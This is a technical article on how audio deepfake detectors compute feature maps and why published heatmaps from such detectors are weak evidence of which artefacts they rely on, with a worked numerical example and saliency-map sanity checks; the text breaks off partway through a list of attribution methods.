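# Feature-map visualisation in audio deepfake detectors and its limits as evidence of what a model detects

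## How an audio deepfake detector works and what a feature map is

An audio deepfake detector estimates whether a person or a machine produced a recording of speech. Most current detectors are neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's weights which properties of the sound its output depends on. Researchers using feature-map visualisation try to find out by taking the grids of numbers that a layer computes for a clip, called feature maps, drawing them as images and comparing the bright areas with the sound. The conclusions such an image can support depend on how the network computes the numbers, which differs a good deal between kinds of detector.

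The terms come from work on protecting systems that verify a speaker's identity by voice. Recorded human speech is *bona fide*, and speech that an attacker presents in its place is a *spoof*. *ASVspoof 2019* (2019), the paper on the third in a series of public detection challenges, covers synthetic speech, converted speech (a recording of one speaker altered to resemble another) and replayed speech. An *artefact* is a trace that generating or altering speech leaves in the sound, such as a click. A *shortcut* is a cue that separates bona fide from spoofed speech in one dataset but is not a trace of synthesis. For example, if the bona fide clips in a training set have longer silences at their ends, a network can do well on that dataset by measuring silence.

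### From waveform to verdict

*Audio Deepfake Detection* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, divides a detector into a front end, which turns the waveform into features, and a back end, which classifies them. The network in *Learning from Yourself* (Xue, Fan and colleagues, 2023) is a convenient example because the paper gives the shape of every layer.

The clip is a list of air-pressure values, 16,000 per second in the ASVspoof data. The front end cuts it into overlapping windows of 1,728 samples (108 milliseconds), each starting 130 samples (about 8 milliseconds) after the one before. A Fourier transform then gives each window's energy at 865 frequencies from 0 to 8,000 Hz, spaced 16,000 / 1,728 ≈ 9.26 Hz apart. The logarithms of these energies, arranged by time and frequency, form a spectrogram. Xue and colleagues fix its length at 600 windows, or frames, which is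 a little under five seconds. They keep only the lowest 45 of the 865 frequency bins, up to about 400 Hz, where the voice's fundamental frequency lies. Artefacts above this range are absent from the input, so the network's feature maps cannot show them.

The back end is a stack of convolutional layers. A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights, typically 3 by 3, that slides over the spectrogram. At each position the layer multiplies the nine values under the filter by the nine weights and adds them up:

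Y(f, t) = b + Σᵢ Σⱼ W(i, j) · X(f + i, t + j), with i and j running from −1 to 1.

Here X is the input, W is the filter and b is a constant. The network then sets negative results to zero. A filter with positive weights in its middle row and negative weights above and below gives large values along a steady harmonic and small values where energy is spread evenly over frequency. Training sets the weights, so nobody chooses what a given filter responds to.

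A layer applies many filters in parallel. Each filter is a *channel*, and the grid of outputs it produces for one clip is its *feature map*. The numbers in the grid are *activations*. From the second layer on, each filter also sums over all the maps of the layer below, so deep channels rarely correspond to anything as simple as a harmonic. In the network of Xue and colleagues, the first convolution turns the 45-by-600 input into 16 maps of the same size. Four blocks of convolutions follow, which in turn produce 32 maps of 45 by 600, 64 of 23 by 300, 128 of 12 by 150, and 256 of 6 by 75.

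The network then pools the 256 maps by averaging each one into a single number, which reduces 115,200 activations to 256. A final layer uses these numbers to compute one output for each class. Averaging discards each activation's position in time and frequency, so the output does not indicate where in the clip the evidence lay.

The outputs yield a score, by convention higher for bona fide speech, and the detector accepts a clip if the score exceeds a threshold θ. Two errors are possible, and Zhang and colleagues define their rates as follows:

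- False acceptance rate, FAR(θ): the number of spoofed clips with a score above θ, divided by the number of all spoofed clips.
- False rejection rate, FRR(θ): the number of bona fide clips with a score of θ or less, divided by the number of all bona fide clips.

Raising the threshold θ lowers the first rate and raises the second. The *equal error rate* (EER) is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal. The best version of Xue and colleagues' network reached an EER of 0.88% on the part of ASVspoof 2019 that contains synthetic and converted speech.

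### How much sound one cell stands for

Between the input and the last block, the number of frames falls from 600 to 75, a factor of eight, and the frequency axis shrinks by nearly the same factor. Neighbouring cells in a final map are therefore 8 × 130 = 1,040 samples, or 65 milliseconds, apart in time and 8 × 9.26 ≈ 74 Hz apart in frequency. Speech can change from one sound to the next within a couple of these time steps, and the whole frequency axis has six cells.

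Each cell depends on a larger part of the input than the step between cells. The part that can influence a cell's value is called its *receptive field*. It grows with every layer, because each 3-by-3 filter reaches one cell further on every side and the cells lie further apart after each reduction. In the shallowest version of the network, which has two such convolutions per block, the receptive field of a cell in the last block measures 1 + 2(1 + 1) + 2(1 + 2) + 2(2 + 4) + 2(4 + 8) = 47 along each axis, or roughly 47 frequency bins by 47 frames. (This assumes that the first convolution in a block does the reducing, as is usual in networks of this type.) The input has only 45 bins, so a cell near the middle of the map can depend on almost the entire frequency range. Along the time axis, 47 frames with their 108-millisecond windows cover nearly half a second.

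Each block of the network also contains a channel-attention unit, which averages every map over the whole clip, uses those averages to compute one weight per channel, and multiplies each map by its weight. A loud passage at the end of a recording can therefore brighten or dim a cell near the beginning.

### Three families of detector

Networks that take spectrograms as input, such as the one above, are the oldest of the three families that recur in this literature. Their feature maps keep a time axis and usually a frequency axis in hertz, which may be unevenly spaced. A mel spectrogram, which imitates human hearing, has coarser rows at high frequencies, and a constant-Q transform has finer rows at low frequencies. With cepstral coefficients, however, each row describes a pattern over all frequencies instead of a single band, because the front end applies a second transform across the spectrum.

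The second family works on the raw waveform. *End-to-End Anti-Spoofing with RawNet2* (Tak, Patino and colleagues, 2020) adapted one such network, RawNet2, from speaker verification. The adapted network starts with 128 band-pass filters at fixed frequencies, so each channel they output is a frequency band. But the next layers convolve only along time and mix all 128 bands at every step, so their output channels have no frequency order. After the last of these layers, a four-second clip becomes 512 channels with 29 time steps each, one step per 137 milliseconds.

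AASIST (Jung, Heo and colleagues, 2021) also starts from the waveform but keeps both the frequency and time axes for longer. It stacks the outputs of 70 band-pass filters like the rows of a spectrogram and runs two-dimensional convolutions over the resulting image. This produces a feature map with axes for channel, spectral bin and time. The later stages are harder to show as a picture. The network takes the largest absolute activation over time for each spectral bin, and the largest over all bins for each moment, and uses the results as the nodes of two graphs, one spectral and one temporal. Attention layers exchange information between all pairs of nodes, and pooling layers discard the nodes with the lowest weights (half of the spectral ones and 30% of the temporal ones in the first round). Jung and colleagues note that the order of the nodes carries no meaning.

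Detectors of the third family use a large speech model that others have already trained without real or fake labels. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) first passes the waveform through seven convolutional layers with 512 channels, which produce one vector every 20 milliseconds, each with a receptive field of 25 milliseconds. During training, stretches of this sequence are hidden, and the model learns to distinguish the correct content of each hidden step from 100 distractors. It uses a Transformer, a network in which every time step can draw on every other. *WavLM* (2021) adds a denoising task to this kind of training and enlarges the training set from 60,000 to 94,000 hours of audio.

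In *Automatic speaker verification spoofing and deepfake detection using wav2vec 2.0* (2022), Tak, Todisco and colleagues built a detector by replacing AASIST's band-pass filters with wav2vec 2.0 and training the two models together. wav2vec 2.0 turns a four-second clip into 201 vectors of 1,024 numbers. A fully connected layer, in which every output is a weighted sum of all inputs, reduces each vector to 128 numbers, and pooling then leaves a grid of 42 by 67. Each of the 42 rows comes from three neighbouring outputs of the fully connected layer, whose order is arbitrary, so no row has a value in hertz, although the paper labels this axis as frequency. *SpAArSIST* (2026), which uses AASIST as the back end of a pretrained speech model, still refers to a spectral and a temporal view. The other axis still represents time, in steps of 60 milliseconds, but the Transformer in wav2vec 2.0 lets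 information travel across the whole clip, so a bright column at two seconds may be caused by something at three seconds.

| Detector and layer | Feature maps | One step in time | Other axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues, last block | 256 of 6 × 75 | 65 ms | 74 Hz per row |
| RawNet2, last residual block | 512 of 29 steps | 137 ms | none |
| AASIST, encoder output | 64, spectral bins × time | several filter outputs pooled together | bands in hertz |
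| wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST, encoder output | 64 of 42 × 67 | 60 ms, with context from the whole clip | no frequency |

The families overlap. *Two Views, One Truth* (2025) combines spectral features with those of a pretrained speech model in a single detector. In such a system, whether the rows of a feature map correspond to frequencies in hertz depends on where its layer sits in the network.

### Datasets and error rates

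Most of the evidence on these detectors comes from four collections of recordings, including ASVspoof 2019, ASVspoof 5 and In-the-Wild. The synthetic and converted speech in ASVspoof 2019 was produced by 19 algorithms, 13 of which appear only in the evaluation set. All of this speech is clean, so it may not reflect real conditions, as Li, Ahmadiadli and Zhang point out in *Audio Anti-Spoofing Detection* (2024). ASVspoof 5 (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, *ASVspoof 5*, 2024) replaces the studio speech with recordings from many more speakers on diverse devices and adds attacks tuned to fool detectors. Its evaluation set also omits the non-speech at the start and end of each recording. The In-the-Wild dataset, from *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (2022), contains 17.2 hours of deepfakes and 20.7 hours of authentic speech from 58 politicians and celebrities.

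PartialSpoof differs from the other datasets and is perhaps the most useful for studying feature maps. *The PartialSpoof Database and Countermeasures for the Detection of Short Fake Speech* (2022) describes how short segments are swapped at random between a real utterance and a generated version of it, and how each segment is labelled. Because the labels show where the fake speech is, researchers can compare a feature map with its known location. The first paper on the data, *An Initial Investigation for Detecting Partially Spoofed Audio* (2021), found that detectors had much more difficulty locating the inserted segments than judging the utterance as a whole.

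Error rates differ between the families. AASIST's best training run had an equal error rate (EER) of 0.83% on ASVspoof 2019. On ASVspoof 5, Wang and colleagues measured 29.12% for the same architecture and 36.04% for RawNet2. At 29.12%, a detector rejects about 40,000 of the evaluation set's 138,688 real recordings and accepts about 158,000 of its 542,086 fakes. The best entry that was allowed outside data and pretrained models had an EER of 2.59%, and most of the strong entries under those rules took their features from a pretrained speech model. Some of the gap comes from extra data and from combining several networks, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the front end. Still, the detectors with the lowest error rates tend to be those whose feature maps have no frequency axis.

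An EER is calculated at a threshold chosen afterwards using the right answers, so it does not show how well a detector works at a threshold set in advance. That same best entry accepted every spoof at the threshold the organisers had derived beforehand, because its scores were all between 0 and 1 and the threshold was below zero. An error rate also does not distinguish a detector that relies on artefacts from one that relies on a shortcut present in both the training and the test data.

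Tak and colleagues compared RawNet2 with a conventional baseline, a simple classifier on cepstral coefficients. The baseline did better over all attacks in ASVspoof 2019, but a version of RawNet2 did better on A17, a notoriously difficult voice-conversion attack. It roughly halved the baseline's detection cost, a measure that weighs the two kinds of error, from 0.352 to 0.181. The network evidently used some cue that the baseline did not. Tak and colleagues suspected that the cue involved phase, pointed to occasional clicks in the A17 recordings, and left testing their hypothesis to later work. A feature map is supposed to help show whether a detector's score changed because of an artefact or something else in the clip.

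## Published feature maps and the claims made from them

A feature map is a grid of numbers, and drawing it as a picture involves a series of decisions. Each decision can make a bright region appear or disappear without any change to the detector.

### From a grid of numbers to a picture

To make a feature map with Xue and colleagues' network, for example, a researcher picks a clip and runs it through the trained network. Long pauses in the speech appear as dark gaps in the map. Many detectors also need inputs of a fixed length and repeat short clips to fill it, so a pattern that recurs across the map may be the same second of sound repeated.

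The next choice is which layer to show. Maps from the first convolution have the same grid as the spectrogram and often look like a filtered copy of it, with harmonics and pauses visible. Maps from the last block are closer to the output, but their grid has only 6 by 75 cells, and they are much harder to match with anything audible. A figure from an early layer therefore tends to look more convincing, although many operations separate it from the detector's output.

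The researcher also chooses which channel to show. The network produces 496 maps of one clip across all its layers, 256 of them in the last block. Suppose the researcher searches the last block for a channel that responds strongly at a suspected artefact, and each channel has a 1% chance of doing so by coincidence. If the channels were independent, the probability that at least one of the 256 matches would be 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 92%.

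Averaging the channels removes that freedom but creates other problems. The final layer may weight one channel towards bona fide and another towards spoof, but the average adds both with the same sign. A channel with large values also dominates the average, even if the final layer gives it almost no weight.

Activations have no natural unit, so researchers often stretch them to run from 0 to 1:

V′ = (V − min) / (max − min),

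where min and max are the smallest and largest values in the map. A map with values between 0 and 0.02 can then look just as bright as one with values between 0 and 20. A single extreme value, such as the response to a click, has a different effect: it pushes everything else towards black.

The researcher has to enlarge a map from the last block to lay it over the spectrogram, and each cell then covers 7.5 rows and 8 columns. Drawing the cells as uniform rectangles shows how coarse the grid is. Interpolating between cells produces smooth blobs with a definite peak, which suggest more precision than the map has.

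A colour scale turns the feature map's values into hues. Rainbow scales change hue abruptly at certain values, so edges appear where the values change gradually. If the map is a transparent overlay on the spectrogram, loud passages show through, and it becomes hard to tell whether a bright area comes from the map or the spectrogram.

Finally, the researcher may show the feature map of a bona fide clip next to that of a spoofed one. Rescaling each map separately makes their brightness incomparable. If the speakers or sentences differ, the maps will also differ for reasons unrelated to synthesis. A fair comparison uses the same words in the same voice and one colour scale for both maps.

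### The argument from brightness to artefacts

The usual argument is short: the layer responds here, artefacts lie here, so the detector detects artefacts. Written out in full, it needs four premises:

1. In this clip, the activations are high in a certain region.
2. The region contains an artefact.
3. The artefact causes the high activations, and nothing else in the region would have done so.
4. The high activations move the score towards spoof.

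The picture supports only the claim that activations are high in the region, and only for the chosen clip, layer and channel. To know that the region contains an artefact, one needs information from outside the map, such as the labels in PartialSpoof or the original recording for comparison. Otherwise the brightness itself becomes the evidence for the artefact, and the argument is circular. Even with an artefact in the right place, the filter may be responding to a loud vowel there, and the same vowel in real speech would then be just as bright. The effect on the score depends on the layers that follow, and a feature map contains none of their weights. (Grad-CAM tries to fill this gap by weighting the maps by the gradient of a class score.)

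Artefacts are more likely in the quiet regions of a spectrogram than in the loud ones. *Rethinking Fake Speech Detection*, presented by Liu, Chen and colleagues at a security conference in 2026, traces many artefacts to the vocoder, the component of a speech synthesiser that turns a spectrogram into a waveform. The spectrogram contains the magnitude at each frequency but not the phase, so the vocoder has to estimate the phase, and the resulting errors are most pronounced at high frequencies, where magnitudes are usually small. The synthesiser also learns quiet details less well, because its loss function compares synthetic with real spectrograms and large magnitudes contribute most to the difference. Liu and colleagues found less texture in synthetic spectrograms than in real ones, and sometimes repetitive patterns among the small magnitudes. If they are right, a bright patch over a loud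 vowel is weak evidence that a detector has found an artefact.

### Attention heatmaps, averaged channels and selected frames

Many published pictures show attention weights rather than the output of a convolution. An attention weight is a number that the network computes from the input and uses to scale other numbers. Its effect depends on what the network does with the scaled numbers afterwards, so a large weight may not mark something important.

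An early example comes from replay detection, the task of recognising speech that an attacker plays back from a loudspeaker. In 2018, Lai, Abad and colleagues, in *Attentive Filtering Networks for Audio Replay Attack Detection*, computed a heatmap A from the log spectrogram S of a clip, multiplied the two cell by cell and added the original spectrogram back:

S* = A · S + S = (1 + A) · S.

Their figures show an input spectrogram alongside the heatmaps that different versions of the network produce. When the network adds the spectrogram back, the heatmap highlights the high-frequency parts of speech. Without this step, the heatmap looks like a summary of the input. The function that computes the final values of A also changes how the heatmap looks. A sigmoid sets each cell independently to a value between 0 and 1. A softmax makes the cells along one axis sum to 1, so a few frequency bins or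 time frames stand out and the rest look dark.

A dark cell may mean little, because the formula weights each cell by 1 + A. With a sigmoid, this factor lies between 1 and 2, so a black cell still enters the classifier with at least half the weight of the brightest one. With a softmax, the factor is barely above 1 for most cells.

Lai and colleagues tested one inference from their heatmaps. They expected the sigmoid and softmax networks to complement each other because the two networks' heatmaps looked so different, and combining the networks did lower the EER. But combining networks often helps even when they share a design, and the test doesn't show whether the high-frequency cells contain traces of the loudspeaker.

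Fan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Dual-Branch Knowledge Distillation for Noise-Robust Synthetic Speech Detection*, show an average over channels. Their detector for noisy recordings removes the noise with one network and then mixes features of the cleaned sound, E, with features of the noisy sound, N. A mask M, which the detector computes for each clip, sets the proportions at every point:

mixture = (1 − M) · E + M · N.

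The figure shows both spectrograms, the mask, and the mean of the mixture's 16 channels for one ASVspoof 2019 clip with added noise. The noise is babble according to the caption but destroyer noise according to the text. Fan and colleagues conclude that the noisy version dominates where someone is speaking and the cleaned version dominates elsewhere. This claim is about speech and silence, and is more modest than a claim about artefacts.

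To support it, they add a box plot of the mask's values, most of which lie between 0.8 and 1, so the noisy version dominates at most points. A colour scale stretched over this range would make 80% look like off and 100% look like on. The box plot omits position, so it can't show whether the high values coincide with speech.

The error rates are more informative than the figure. Removing the mixing module raised the equal error rate on unfamiliar noise from 5.40% to 6.87%. Using a fixed blend of 70% cleaned and 30% noisy speech instead gave 6.37%. This blend is the same at every point and still recovers about a third of the module's benefit, so the placement shown in the figure can account for at most the other two thirds.

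*Fine-Grained Frame Modeling in Multi-Head Self-Attention for Speech Deepfake Detection* (Phuong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that marks moments in time. The detector puts a stack of attention layers on top of XLS-R, a multilingual relative of wav2vec 2.0. Each layer has several parallel attention units, or heads, and each head computes how strongly a summary vector draws on every frame of the clip. The detector marks the 24 frames with the highest values for each head, counts the marks on each frame, smooths the counts over seven neighbouring frames and selects the 24 frames with the highest totals. Two further layers refine the selected frames, and the detector classifies the clip from the summary vector.

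Red lines in the figure mark the selected frames on the spectrograms of one bona fide and one deepfake clip. Phuong and colleagues report that the lines fall on energetic speech and avoid silence in both. But the network always selects 24 frames, out of about 200 in a four-second clip. If speech fills 80% of the clip, a random selection would put an average of about 19 lines on speech. A preference for speech also cannot be what separates the classes, since it appears in both clips. Frames outside the selection still affect the verdict, because the summary vector has already drawn on the whole clip in earlier layers.

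One of their experiments bears indirectly on silence. They varied the number of frames per head and wrote that using more than 24 made the results worse on all three test sets, probably because it let in silent frames. Their results did get worse on the two sets from the 2021 ASVspoof challenge, but on In-the-Wild the EER fell from 6.82% with 24 frames to 6.66% with 40.

*RPRA-ADD* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the boldest claim. Its detector contains an autoencoder, a network that compresses a spectrogram and rebuilds it. Training penalises rebuilding errors on real audio only, so the autoencoder should rebuild fakes less accurately. The detector cuts the spectrogram into patches of 16 by 16 cells, compares the rebuilt patches with the originals and uses a softmax to turn the errors into attention weights.

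For each of four datasets, the figure shows the weights for a real sample and for a fake one from Encodec, a neural audio codec. The weights are high where the energy is high. Fu and colleagues conclude that the detector attends to speech segments with forgery traces and can localise them. They also show that fakes have larger reconstruction errors than real clips overall, so the error carries information about the class. This does not establish that the error is largest where the traces are, because a patch full of harmonics has more detail to reconstruct than a silent one, even in real speech.

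It isn't even clear that these weights affect the verdict. The network multiplies the features Fᵢ of patch i by the weight wᵢ, adds the result to the original features and applies layer normalisation (LN), which subtracts the mean of a set of numbers and divides by their standard deviation:

F′ᵢ = LN(Fᵢ + wᵢFᵢ) = LN((1 + wᵢ)Fᵢ).

If LN normalises each patch separately, as is usual in Transformers, the factor 1 + wᵢ cancels out and the weights have practically no effect. If it normalises all patches together, the effect is probably still small, because the weights of the roughly 500 patches in a ten-second input add up to 1, an average of 0.002 each. Training the detector without the attention module would show whether the module contributes anything. Fu and colleagues tested several other components this way, but not this one.

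### DSVAE, a detector with a built-in map

Yadav, Bhagtani and colleagues (2023), in *DSVAE*, went further and made the map a working part of the detector. An encoder compresses the mel spectrogram X into 512 numbers, and a decoder expands these numbers into a map A. The network multiplies A and X cell by cell, and a classifier C, which receives only the product, computes the probability that the clip is synthetic:

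score = C(A · X).

The first stage of training uses only real recordings and produces a separate encoder for what all speech has in common. In the second stage, this encoder stays fixed while the rest of the network learns what distinguishes the classes. One part of the loss rewards correct classification, and another pushes the 512-number vectors of the two classes apart. A third penalises large values in the map, but only for bona fide clips, to keep the network from letting the whole spectrogram through. The detector reached an EER of 2.16% on ASVspoof 2019, while the best of the 16 methods it was compared with reached 5.26%.

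The figure from Yadav and colleagues shows seven randomly selected clips, which is better than a hand-picked example. For each clip it gives the spectrogram, a reconstruction and the product A · X. Yadav and colleagues write that the product highlights the regions that contributed to the decision. They observe that it follows the high-energy frequency bands and infer that these bands most likely contain the information that separates real from synthetic speech.

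The map's place in the network does guarantee something. The classifier has no other input, so where A is zero it receives zero, whatever the sound at that point. But the network computes A from the whole spectrogram, including the cells that A then blanks out. If cₖ is the classifier's sensitivity to cell k of the product, the chain rule gives the effect of a small change in cell k of the spectrogram:

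∂score/∂Xₖ = cₖAₖ + Σⱼ cⱼXⱼ · ∂Aⱼ/∂Xₖ.

When Aₖ is zero, the first term vanishes but the sum remains. Silence at the start of a clip can therefore change the map elsewhere, and so change the verdict, even though the silence appears black in the picture. A bright cell may have no effect through the product, because the classifier may not use it (cₖ = 0).

The training also allows a solution in which location hardly matters. The 512 numbers already separate the classes before the decoder computes the map, and the penalty pushes the map towards zero only for bona fide clips. A map that is dim everywhere for bona fide clips and bright everywhere for fakes would keep the penalty low and let the classifier separate the two by overall brightness.

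The observation about energetic bands doesn't rule this out, because the figure shows A · X, not A. If A is the same everywhere, the product is a paler copy of the spectrogram, with the loud bands brightest. Loud cells can look brighter even when A is higher in quiet cells. For example, a loud cell with X = 10 and A = 0.2 has a product of 2, while a quiet cell with X = 1 and A = 1 has a product of 1. The loud cell looks twice as bright, although its weight is one fifth of the quiet cell's. A picture of A alone would show which cells have the most weight.

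Another result suggests that silence did affect the verdict. The detector recognised fewer than 10% of the clips from A17, the difficult voice-conversion attack. Silence at the start makes up 26% of these clips on average, compared with 8% for A14, another attack the detector wasn't trained on. When Yadav and colleagues cut the silence from the A17 clips, accuracy rose but stayed below that for the other attacks. A picture of energetic bands would not show this. The cut also moves the speech earlier, so the result doesn't prove that the detector was measuring silence. Applying the same cut to bona fide clips would show whether the detector had become better at recognising fakes or was classing any clip with an abrupt start as fake.

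They also tested the detector on 18,500 recordings from the 2021 ASVspoof challenge with the silences removed. They call it robust because its accuracy was 84.09%, but its EER was 38.28%, not far from the 50% of random guessing. The EER was 32.28% on recordings from the same sources, many of them compressed, with the silences left in.

| Source | What the picture shows | Clips | Claim | Check reported |
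|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | heatmap applied to the input | one per figure | high-frequency speech stands out | EER of combined networks |
| Fan and colleagues | mask and mean of 16 channels | 1 | noisy version dominates in speech | mask values; EER without mixing |
| Phuong and colleagues | frames selected in the final block | 2 | selection avoids silence | EER of variants |
| Fu and colleagues | attention weight per patch | 8 | detector localises forgery traces | rebuilding errors of whole clips |
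| Yadav and colleagues | map times spectrogram | 7 | regions contributed to the decision | none of the map itself |

None of these checks involves changing the highlighted part of the sound and measuring the score again. All five pictures highlight speech or high-energy regions, although the detectors differ widely in design. Real and fake audio both contain high-energy speech, so this pattern does little to explain how any of the detectors distinguishes between them.

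### Pictures without a time axis

Some figures omit position altogether. A common method is t-SNE, which plots each clip's feature vector as a dot on a plane so that similar vectors are close together. Two separate clusters mean that the network separates the classes, which the error rate already shows. Yadav and colleagues attribute the low accuracy on A17 to the overlap between its dots and the bona fide ones, but the overlap and the low accuracy are largely the same fact.

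*BreathNet* (Ye, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses t-SNE to plot the last hidden features of a detector meant to learn from breathing sounds, which synthesisers often reproduce badly. A separate model marks the frames that contain breaths, and a module rescales the features accordingly during training. The plot cannot show whether breaths matter to the detector, so the evidence comes from training it without the module. The EER then rose from 4.70% to 6.16% on In-the-Wild but fell slightly, from 1.15% to 1.06%, on one of the 2021 ASVspoof sets.

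This is better evidence than a picture, but it concerns the module's value in training and doesn't show that the finished detector responds to breaths. The In-the-Wild figure is also sensitive to changes unrelated to breathing. It rose to 11.10% when Ye and colleagues reduced one dimension of the final classifier from 512 to 256.

### Listening to a map

A researcher can also turn a map with time and frequency axes into sound by enlarging it to the size of the spectrogram, multiplying the two, restoring the phase of the original recording and applying an inverse Fourier transform. The result is the original clip with the sounds in the map's dark regions made quieter. Fan and colleagues use the last two steps to turn their cleaned spectrograms back into speech. A map with no frequency axis, as in detectors based on wav2vec 2.0, can only control the clip's volume over time.

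Listening helps identify what is in a bright region. Most people recognise a click, a breath or a vowel by ear, while finding them in a spectrogram takes practice. But the sound depends on the same choices of layer, channel and scale as the picture. A map that follows energy produces slightly muffled but otherwise ordinary speech. Sharp borders in the map can add ringing and chirps, which a listener might mistake for traces of synthesis. And because the phase comes from the original recording, the method can't show whether the detector responded to phase, as Tak and colleagues suspected for A17.

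Listening is also a poor guide to what helps a detector. Liu and colleagues point out that people notice artefacts in audio less readily than artefacts in images. When Fan and colleagues replaced their own noise-removal network with a pretrained one, they listened to its output and found that it had removed almost all the noise. Yet the detector given this output had an EER of 21.75%, compared with 5.40% for their complete system. They suspect that the pretrained network removed too much and distorted the speech, which made real and fake harder to tell apart.

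## Why a bright region need not explain the verdict

A cell's brightness in a feature map is a different quantity from its effect on the detector's score. In a detector small enough to work out by hand, a brighter cell can change the score less than a dimmer one.

### A detector with six cells

Suppose the last convolutional layer of a detector has three channels, each with six cells in time order. The detector averages each channel over its cells, as in the network of Xue and colleagues. It then multiplies each average by a weight and adds the results to get a score. In this example, the detector classifies a clip as a spoof if the score is above zero.

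Channel 1 responds to loudness and has a weight of 0.02. Channel 2 responds to a faint tone that a synthesiser leaves behind, and its weight is 10. Channel 3 responds to something typical of real speech, say a breath, and its weight is −2. For one clip, the three averages are 5, 0.2 and 0.5, so

score = 0.02 × 5 + 10 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.1 + 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.1.

The score is a sum over channels and cells, so it can equally well be split by cell. If A₁ᵢ, A₂ᵢ and A₃ᵢ are the activations of the three channels in cell i, the cell contributes

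cᵢ = (0.02 · A₁ᵢ + 10 · A₂ᵢ − 2 · A₃ᵢ) / 6.

| Cell | Loudness | Tone | Breath | Mean of the channels | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 0.030 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 3.67 | −0.973 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2.33 | 0.023 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.40 | 2.000 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.67 | 0.017 |

A picture of the channel average shows the values in the fifth column. Cell 2 is the brightest, but it pushes the score towards bona fide. The verdict depends on cell 5, which is the second darkest. Setting its activations to zero lowers the score to −0.9, and the detector then classifies the clip as real. The other four cells contribute 0.07 in total. Their order by brightness happens to match their order by contribution, so only cells 2 and 5, the two that matter to the verdict, are misplaced. Across all six cells, the correlation between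 brightness and contribution is −0.71.

These numbers are invented. In a real detector, brightness and contribution may well agree, but the picture looks the same whether they do or not.

### What the picture leaves out

Swapping the weights of the tone and breath channels, so that breath has 10 and tone has −2, changes the score to 0.1 − 0.4 + 5.0 = 4.7. The picture is unchanged and the verdict is still spoof, but the verdict is now due to cell 2.

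The weights can also change the sign of a region's evidence without changing the picture. With weights of −10 for the tone and 2 for the breath, the score is 0.1 − 2.0 + 1.0 = −0.9, and the verdict is now bona fide. A detector needs evidence of real speech as well as of spoofing, and both can be equally bright. A bright region in a spoofed clip may therefore be evidence of real speech, though readers tend to take it as evidence of spoofing.

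Averaging the channels also makes the picture depend on the units of each one, which are arbitrary. Multiply the weights and the constant of the tone filter by 10, and divide the tone's weight in the final layer by 10. The tone activation in cell 5 is now 12 instead of 1.2, its weight is 1 instead of 10, and the detector gives every possible clip exactly the same score as before. In the picture, however, cell 5 now has a mean of 4.0 and is the brightest of all. (This works because setting negative values to zero commutes with multiplying by a positive number.)

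Two detectors with identical behaviour can therefore produce different pictures. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists several properties that a good attribution map should have, including that networks computing the same function should get the same map. Another, completeness, requires the values in a map to add up to the score, or to the difference between the score and that of a baseline input. The contributions in the table add up to 1.1, as they should, but the channel means add up to 11.4, which doesn't correspond to anything the detector computes.

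Showing a single channel avoids the averaging, but rescaling each picture can still hide the difference between two verdicts. A second clip, identical except for a tone a hundred times weaker (0.012 instead of 1.2), would score 0.1 + 0.02 − 1.0 = −0.88, so the detector would accept it as real. If the two clips' tone channels are rescaled separately, they look identical, each showing one white cell on black.

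The example is a favourable case because each cell has its own contribution to the score. This is true only because the detector combines the cells after the feature map solely by adding them. If it multiplied the activations of two cells together, there would be no obvious way to divide the product between them. More generally, Wang and colleagues point out that an attribution map has as many unknowns as the input has features, but only one score to determine them, so infinitely many maps fit. Requirements such as completeness narrow the choice, but the review warns that a map can satisfy them and still not be useful.

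### Faults that six cells cannot show

A bright cell 5 also need not mark where the sound occurs in the recording, although the example treats it that way. In the last block of Xue and colleagues' network, the receptive fields overlap so much that one frame of sound can affect about six neighbouring cells, as many as the example has in total. A filter can therefore learn to respond in cell 5 to a tone under cell 3. The bright cell shows where the response appears in the feature map, and the tone itself could be a quarter of a second away in the recording.

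Smooth interpolation can hide a cell altogether. Cells 4, 5 and 6 have means of 0.33, 0.40 and 1.67. Interpolation turns them into a slope that rises towards cell 6, and a viewer would not guess that the verdict comes from the darkest part of that slope.

Loudness is a harder problem because it correlates with so much else. In the example, the channel average has a correlation of 0.95 with the loudness channel, which contributes only 0.1 of the score. In speech, vowels are loud, so any artefact that a synthesiser leaves in them will lie in a loud region. A map that merely follows energy will then cover the artefact, and a figure showing both will seem to show that the model detected it. The energetic bands that Yadav and colleagues observed in DSVAE's maps could be explained this way.

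Finally, researchers can choose which clip to show, just as they can choose which channel. If a map matches a suspected artefact by coincidence in 5% of clips, someone who looks through 50 clips can expect to find two or three good illustrations. Readers cannot correct for this if the figure caption does not say how the clip was chosen.

### Resetting the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes two tests of whether attribution maps for image classifiers change when the network's weights do. Both replace the trained network with one that has learned nothing relevant, then compute the map again for the same image. If the map hardly changes, it cannot explain what the trained network learned.

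The first test resets the weights to random values. Its cascading form starts with the layer nearest the output and works towards the input, computing a new map after each step. Another form resets one layer at a time and leaves the others unchanged. The second test trains a network on data with shuffled labels, which the network can only memorise. Adebayo and colleagues trained such networks to more than 95% accuracy on their training data, but the networks did no better than guessing on new images.

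The networks ranged from small ones for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing to Inception v3, a large classifier of photographs, which they reset in 17 steps. They tested several kinds of map:

- The *gradient* map gives the change in the class score for a small change in each pixel. SmoothGrad averages this map over noisy copies of the image.
- *Gradient × input* multiplies the gradient by the image. *Integrated gradients* averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the result by the difference between the two.
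- *Guided backpropagation* computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network.
- Grad-CAM and *guided Grad-CAM*, which is the product of Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation.

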